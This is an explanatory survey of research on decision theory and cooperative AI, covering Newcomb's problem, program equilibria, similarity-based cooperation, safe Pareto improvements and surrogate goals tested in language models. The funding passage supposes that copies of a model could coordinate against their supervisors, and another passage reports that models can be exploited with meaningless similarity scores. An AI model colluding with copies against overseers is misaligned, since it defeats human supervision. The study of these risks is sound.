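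Cooper and colleagues generalize this to predictors and near-copies that don't literally simulate anyone. They describe the agent's policy by the probability it gives each action, and use a "dependence function" to describe how each correlated part of the world responds to that policy. The main theorem requires that this function be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the policy produces a smooth, roughly proportional change in the response, and that the correlated parties randomize independently each time they act. One can then assign probabilities to the agent being each of these parties so that a policy passes CDT's test exactly when, judged in advance, no small shift towards any action would improve the expected result.

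The best advance policy always passes this test, but bad policies can pass too. In one example, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma against a less decisive twin who has to choose twice. Three policies pass: the best possible one (cooperating about 88% of the time), the worst possible one (cooperating about 36% of the time), and always defecting. So the theorem shows that CDT can be compatible with the best policy, but not that a CDT agent would find it.

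The smoothness condition also matters. It fails if, for example, a predictor leaves the box empty at the slightest chance that the agent will two-box, because a tiny change in policy then makes a large difference. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, no reasonable assignment of probabilities makes CDT compatible with the best policy. An assignment is reasonable in their sense if the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist and gives no weight to situations that can't arise.

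The defence also fails against the adversarial offer if the buyer can't randomize. Suppose he expects both himself and his simulation to decline. If he is real, both boxes are full and he would gain $2 by buying one. If he is the simulation, buying costs him nothing, because the real buyer will decline anyway. So he wants to buy, and declining is again unstable.

A committed two-boxer can also object to the beliefs themselves. An agent can reasonably wonder whether she is a simulation if the predictor runs simulations, but much less reasonably if it merely looked up how philosophy students usually choose. The general theorem requires her to act as though she might be the prediction even in the second case. The probabilities also aren't unique, since infinitely many assignments work in any one problem. They look chosen to produce the right policy, and someone who doubts that the policy is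 right has little reason to adopt them.

### Learning by testing promises

EDT also has a gap, because it needs the probability of each state given each act but doesn't explain where an agent should get these probabilities. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) approach this problem through learning. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and, after each one, learns only the reward from the option it chose.

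They also want a theory for agents with limited computing power. Suppose one option pays 1 if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise, while another pays 0.6 for certain. Standard theory requires the agent to work out the digit, which no realistic agent can do. The sensible choice is the certain 0.6, and their theory should justify that choice.

In much of the existing work on learning, the agent's goal is to minimize regret, which is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single option, with everything else in each round left as it was. In Newcomb's problem repeated with a perfect predictor, an agent that always one-boxes earns $1,000,000 a round, but its regret grows by $1,000 a round because taking both boxes would have earned it that much more. An agent that always two-boxes earns only $1,000 a round but has no regret. To bring its average regret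 down to zero, an agent has to two-box in almost every round, which means giving up nearly all the money.

Oesterheld and colleagues drop regret and judge an agent by the rewards it actually gets. A *bounded rational inductive agent* is a learner that chooses among competing recommendations by testing whether their promised rewards arrive. Each "hypothesis" is a procedure that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. One way to build the agent is to hold an auction in every round:

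1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more than its current wealth.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts its promise as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward arrives.
4. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance. The total handed out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's own allowance adds up to infinity over time, so none is shut out forever.

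If $1,000,000 counts as a reward of 1, $1,000 counts as 0.001. A hypothesis that recommends two-boxing and promises 0.9 loses 0.899 each time it wins and must save up its allowance before it can bid that much again. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises 0.95 gains 0.05 each time and can keep bidding.

The formal criterion doesn't mention auctions. Write e for the agent's estimate in a round, r for the reward it gets and h for a hypothesis's promise. The agent must meet two conditions:

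- **No overestimation:** the average of e − r over all rounds so far is at most zero in the limit.
- **Coverage:** for each hypothesis, either h exceeds e in only finitely many rounds, or the agent tests the hypothesis and the sum of r − h over those tests falls towards minus infinity.

The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises a higher reward than the agent expects only if it has tested the hypothesis and found that the reward falls short. This requirement leads to one-boxing against a perfect predictor. Consider a hypothesis that always recommends one box and promises a reward of exactly 1. Every test yields that reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Since the agent may not overestimate its rewards, its average reward must also approach 1, and only one-boxing yields that much.

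The same argument applies to playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If two copies have the same history and always choose alike, "cooperate and expect 3" proves accurate whenever either agent tests it, and both learn to cooperate. Two agents that meet the criterion but aren't copies aren't guaranteed to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that they can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure for itself, which here is 1. This permits steady cooperation at 3 each, but also outcomes barely better than mutual defection. Regret minimizers always end up defecting. Cooperation here doesn't rely on threats of future punishment, because each agent cares only about the current round.

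Such agents are computable, though they need slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they test. The guarantees hold only in the long run, so the theory gives no advice to someone who faces Newcomb's problem once. A causal decision theorist can also object that she wants to know what the other option would have paid, which the theory deliberately leaves undefined. The theory does show that an agent judged by its earnings learns to one-box, but two-boxers have never really denied that.

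### What trained AI systems do

Ordinary training may push AI systems the other way. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied learners that estimate the value of each action, in environments that respond to how likely the learner is to take each action. They proved that such a learner can settle on a policy only if every action the policy might take is optimal while the policy is held fixed, which sometimes rules out the best policy.

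In 2025, Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen sought funding on the grants site Manifund for work on how AI systems reason about decision theory. One aim was to reduce "spurious" leanings towards CDT, which a system picks up without good arguments for them. They wrote that most reinforcement learning with several agents leads to CDT-like behaviour, and that traditional game theory implicitly assumes CDT. Developers might therefore train systems towards it without noticing.

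They worried that such a leaning would last, because an agent that follows CDT has reason to make its successors follow something like it. Greater intelligence therefore wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. People who know little about decision theory might also take their views from language models. The proposal lists two main harms. Others could exploit the systems with schemes like the adversarial offer, and the systems would miss chances to cooperate, including with agents they can't affect. The planned remedies included training data, system prompts and instructions for the people who rate models' answers.

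Thomas Larsen, one of the funders, thought highly of the team but called the work "sign uncertain", meaning that success might do harm. He didn't explain how, but the proposal mentions that developers might train systems towards CDT to make them easier to control. Copies of a model that cooperate without communicating could be useful to their users, but presumably they could also coordinate against the people supervising them. The applicants thought that training only particular systems towards CDT would be compatible with their plans. Larsen funded the project anyway, and later gave it the rest of his grant budget.

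The team then focused on measuring language models' conceptual reasoning. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues described in an August 2026 post, combines three tests. One, with 60% of the weight, compares models' ratings of arguments with those of human experts. Another, with 20%, checks whether models' stated probabilities and preferences are consistent. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about predictors and near-copies.

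Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. This result counts against the forecast in the 2025 proposal, which described AI systems as bad at decision theory and predicted that they would stay relatively bad at it. Models had more room to improve on the other two tests. Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score on the index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

A high DTBench score doesn't show which theory a model follows. The 407 questions have correct answers and test whether the model can work out the implications of a given situation. A philosopher who would defect against her own copy can still explain why EDT recommends cooperating, so her own view wouldn't lower her score. DTBench has another 130 questions about which theory a model favours, but Cooper and colleagues leave these out of the index.

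A model's choices in a real negotiation with a copy of itself might differ from those answers, particularly if its training in such games rewarded defection. The 2025 proposal included an experiment on the link between behavior and answers. It would train language models by having them play games like the prisoner's dilemma against themselves, then check whether their stated opinions on decision theory change.

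## Cooperation between AI agents that can read, resemble or represent one another

Training affects how two AI agents treat each other, but their designers can also let them read each other's code, tell them how similar they are, or change their goals before they interact. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) built FOCAL's research agenda around possibilities like these, which game theorists had little reason to study when the players were people and firms.

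They argue that giving each agent nearly the right goals may not be enough. In their example, two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Humans care only about this overall quality. Each agent values it equally, but also gets a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and the other then does better by dropping to 5. This undercutting stops only at 0, where the service is worthless and each agent gets 2. The same thing happens with more quality levels, even though the bonus can then be tiny compared with the quality at stake.

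People often escape such traps because they meet again and can punish each other. AI agents may meet only once, but they have other ways to escape. Different people may use near-copies of the same agent. One agent can read another's code, or run it to see what it does. Developers can choose an agent's goals, and can also remove its options step by step, as in a disarmament treaty where each side waits for proof of the other's last step before taking its next.

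### Choosing a program instead of an act

When an agent knows that the other player can read it or reasons as it does, it faces the decision-theoretic question of whether to treat its own choice as evidence about the other player's. Oesterheld's papers on game theory often avoid this question by asking what the agent's designer should do. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads a program before filling the box, writing the program is like making a binding commitment before the prediction. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommend the same choice to the designer.

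In a *program game*, Alice and Bob each submit a program. Each program receives the other's code and then cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither could gain by submitting a different program. Ordinary game theory can handle this because Alice and Bob choose their programs independently and no one sees their reasoning.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed it in 2004, and others had described it in the 1980s. If Alice and Bob both submit it, each gets 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. A single different character in the code therefore ends cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds with AI managers that would both gain by giving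 to a shared cause instead of their own local ones, but each manager may need code specific to its fund, so the two programs would never match.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each runs the other forever. Oesterheld's 2019 program, called εGroundedFairBot, solves the problem with a little randomness:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate.
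2. Otherwise, run the other player's program against this one and copy its move.

When two such programs meet, each call has a probability ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.1, the chain contains ten calls on average, counting the first. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it called, so both players always cooperate.

A program that always defects gets 5 in the 10% of cases where its opponent cooperates without looking, and 1 otherwise:

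0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4

This is much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces the defector's payoff to 1.04, but the average chain grows to a hundred calls. Defecting only some of the time doesn't beat cooperating either, provided ε is no more than a third. The opponent can't cooperate only when it is simulated, because it receives the same inputs in the simulation as in the real game.

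Oesterheld's program responds to what the other program does, not to how it is written. However, it also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, earning 3 where it could have earned 5, which matters if such programs are common. Bob loses nothing by replacing his copy of Oesterheld's program with an unconditional cooperator, but then Alice would gain by defecting.

The program also has trouble with three or more players. Each call may have to run two other programs, each of which runs two more, so calls can multiply faster than they end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, generalize the program to games with more than two players. If all the programs have access to the same random numbers, the new versions can sustain essentially any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could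 force on it. Without shared random numbers, they still sustain many more outcomes than the 2019 program, but Cooper and her co-authors prove that simulation alone can't then sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's approach can.

Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that studying the designers' choice leaves out how the agent itself should learn or reason. They want a learning system that discovers something like Oesterheld's program on its own. The learners in the previous section that test promised rewards are guaranteed to cooperate only with exact copies.

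### When agents see only how similar they are

Companies may not want to reveal an agent's code, and a neural network can hardly take another network of its own size as input. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues therefore let each agent see a single number, which is a noisy measure of how differently the two agents' policies behave.

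In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold for their agent. Each agent sees a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If Alice lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so her agent cooperates 80% of the time and Bob's 90%. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, and Alice's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9 because she loses more from Bob's agent defecting than she gains from her own agent defecting.

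If a lone defector gets 5 instead, the same change raises Alice's average to 3.08, and the cooperative thresholds are no longer an equilibrium. Another way of measuring difference could restore cooperation. The main theorem shows that for any outcome that gives each player at least what the other can't stop it from getting (1 each in the prisoner's dilemma), some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium.

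This includes lopsided outcomes, which seems odd for cooperation based on similarity. A second theorem covers symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. If the similarity measure meets some natural conditions, such as rating copies as the most similar, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Full transparency, by contrast, leaves many unequal equilibria that players may disagree about.

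The team also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way, using a more complex prisoner's dilemma in which agents can cooperate to any degree. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully. In "alternating best-response training", the two networks take turns improving against each other's current policy. When the networks started out random, this training led to defection in all 26 runs, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar agents is worthwhile only if the opponent also does so, which a random opponent doesn't.

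So the team added a pre-training stage. Each network separately learned to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents, which taught it to cooperate with the copy and defect against the random opponents. After the same alternating training, 26 of 28 pairs cooperated partially. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pre-training, so the alternating training undid part of what they had learned. Training against random opponents also prepares a network poorly for a capable agent that has learned to exploit others.

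The team also tried "opponent shaping", in which each learner considers how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Without pre-training, this sometimes produced cooperation that persisted through further best-response training, but the method was much less reliable. With the most successful settings, 13 of 20 runs ended with both players doing better than mutual defection, and the average payoff in those runs was only about −4.3.

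Language models can respond to similarity without any such training. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting at higher levels.

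The models that cooperated often treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They also had to assume what the other player would do otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating has the higher expected payoff at scores above 71% if an unmatched player makes the opposite choice, but at scores above 33% if an unmatched player always defects. Most models assumed the latter. Two agents that agree on how similar they are could therefore still disagree about whether to cooperate.

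More worryingly, the source of the score made little difference to the models' behavior. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the prompt said that the scores compared random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Someone could exploit these models with a meaningless similarity score. Kundu and colleagues also computed real scores from the models' answers to test questions. The models mostly cooperated when the scores were based on moral dilemmas, but scores based on a very hard knowledge exam were so low that the models almost always defected.

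### Improving a game without predicting its outcome

Even agents that can make binding deals may disagree about which deal is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that help everyone without settling that question. In the paper's "Demand Game", two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can send its military or only its leader.

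| | Demand, military | Refrain, military | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Demand, military** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, military** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does worse unarmed than armed, whatever the other chooses, so both will arm, and only the four cells at the top left matter. Each country would like to be the only one to demand the desert, but if both demand it, they go to war. The parliaments leave the decision to expert representatives and have no idea what the experts will choose.

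Both parliaments can do better by changing their instructions. They tell the representatives to leave the military at home, and to treat two unarmed demands as if they were worth −3 to each country. The representatives now face this game:

| | Demand | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed part of the original game, so the representatives should make the same choices as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and the countries really get 1 each instead of −3. Every other result pays what it did before. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the instructions given to agents that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have played. (The principals here are the two countries.)

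The size of the gain depends on how the representatives play. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war has a probability of 1/16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can adopt the change without knowing how the representatives will play. Each parliament must make its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour, and the instructions then work like the programs in a program equilibrium.

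The argument assumes that agents ignore options that are always worse, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions are plausible for careful agents, but the second could fail if names influence behaviour. Suppose both representatives would have refrained in the original game, but Bobbesia's is bolder with no soldiers around and demands the desert. Aliceland then gets 0 instead of 1, so the improvement isn't safe.

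*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) later examined how hard it is to derive improvements from such assumptions. Under arbitrary assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond, checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that a few simple rules are enough for most natural assumptions, including the two above. One rule is that if game A corresponds to game B and B to C, then A corresponds to C.

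### Surrogate goals and their tests in language models

A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. It is a harmless extra goal given to an agent so that threats target it instead of what the principal values. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob's AI agent gives up a local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

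Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but this would hurt Alice's bargaining position and give her a reason to resist the change. A surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, but it doesn't give her a reason to switch threats either, so Bob might also make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original kind of threat. Alice must also believe that the agent really has the new goal.

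Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** explain surrogate goals to the model and ask it to adopt one.
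- **Fine-tuning:** train the model to answer money-burning threats as it answers ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and answer that in a fresh context.
- **Three steps with training:** do the same with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, with the three-step method a close second and prompting far behind. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. It also deals with the worry about names, because the model that answers sees only the ordinary threat and, if the translation is accurate, cannot treat the two kinds of threat differently.

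The experiments used old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also refused to translate so often that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target could respond in other ways, such as running its own advertisements. No threatener took part, so the experiments don't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

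### Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

One objection is that the players will disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose the countries in the Demand Game could choose any peaceful result for when both make demands. Aliceland would want a result that gives it the desert, and Bobbesia would want the desert for itself. Either result is better than war for both countries, but if each insists on its own, they may adopt neither.

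*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives a partial answer. Its programs first compute what the players' original programs would have done. If the result is wasteful, they "renegotiate" to an outcome that is better for both. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that accepts any renegotiated outcome that gives her at least her lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the armed part of the Demand Game, that payoff is 0, which a country gets by giving up the desert. So both countries can avoid the −3 of war without agreeing on a particular improvement. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee a player more than her lowest efficient payoff.

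However, this assumes that a player doesn't expect others to bargain harder just because she is willing to renegotiate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni lists this among the assumptions that need more work, along with the assumptions that players commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances. He adds that people who expect conflict to do little harm may make bigger demands from the start. If Aliceland appoints a more aggressive representative because war is no longer possible, Bobbesia could end up worse off than before. An improvement is therefore safe only relative to how the agents would have played without it, and each player needs some assurance that the other hasn't changed how its agent would have played.

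### Commitments that outsiders can check

Bobbesia would also have to know what Aliceland's representative really wants, which is hard to verify if the representative is a person and may be hard if it is an AI system. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses promises that anyone can check afterwards by looking at what the players did. In its example, two countries dispute a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by announcement or with its navy. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they go to war and each loses 10. Both countries may expect to get the 5, so they can't agree on a fixed split.

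They can instead play a "token game". Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, then they reveal the papers together and carry out the result they agreed on beforehand for that combination. Sauerberg and Oesterheld choose results that turn a payoff of *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. The 5 stays at 5, the 0 becomes 2 and the 2 becomes 3.2, while two "navy" papers lead to war only some of the time. The extra value comes from joint actions that the countries would never take on their own. Because the token game is equivalent to the original, they should write down what they would have done anyway, and neither does worse than in the original game.

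Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, later added promises to destroy some of one's own winnings, to pay the other player, or to pay an outsider. Paying an outsider works even in a simple game of Chicken, where each driver loses 9 in a crash and the two receive a total of 6 in every other outcome. The drivers play a token version and promise never to crash for real. If the token game ends in a crash, they give the 24 they have saved to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance, so each still ends up with −9. An outsider who thinks each driver will dare with probability 1/6 expects a token crash one time in 36 and should pay up to 2/3 for this right. At that price, the drivers gain 1/3 each, however the token game ends. With a suitable buyer, such an improvement exists in almost any game where the players' interests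 aren't completely opposed.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often the other methods work by searching for safe improvements in 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options. Token games with payments or with destroyed winnings produced larger and more frequent improvements than the earlier methods, and payments helped most. Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so the results are better evidence about which methods are more powerful than about how often any of them would help in practice. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains. Changing the agents' goals, as in the Demand Game, tended to leave less to disagree about.
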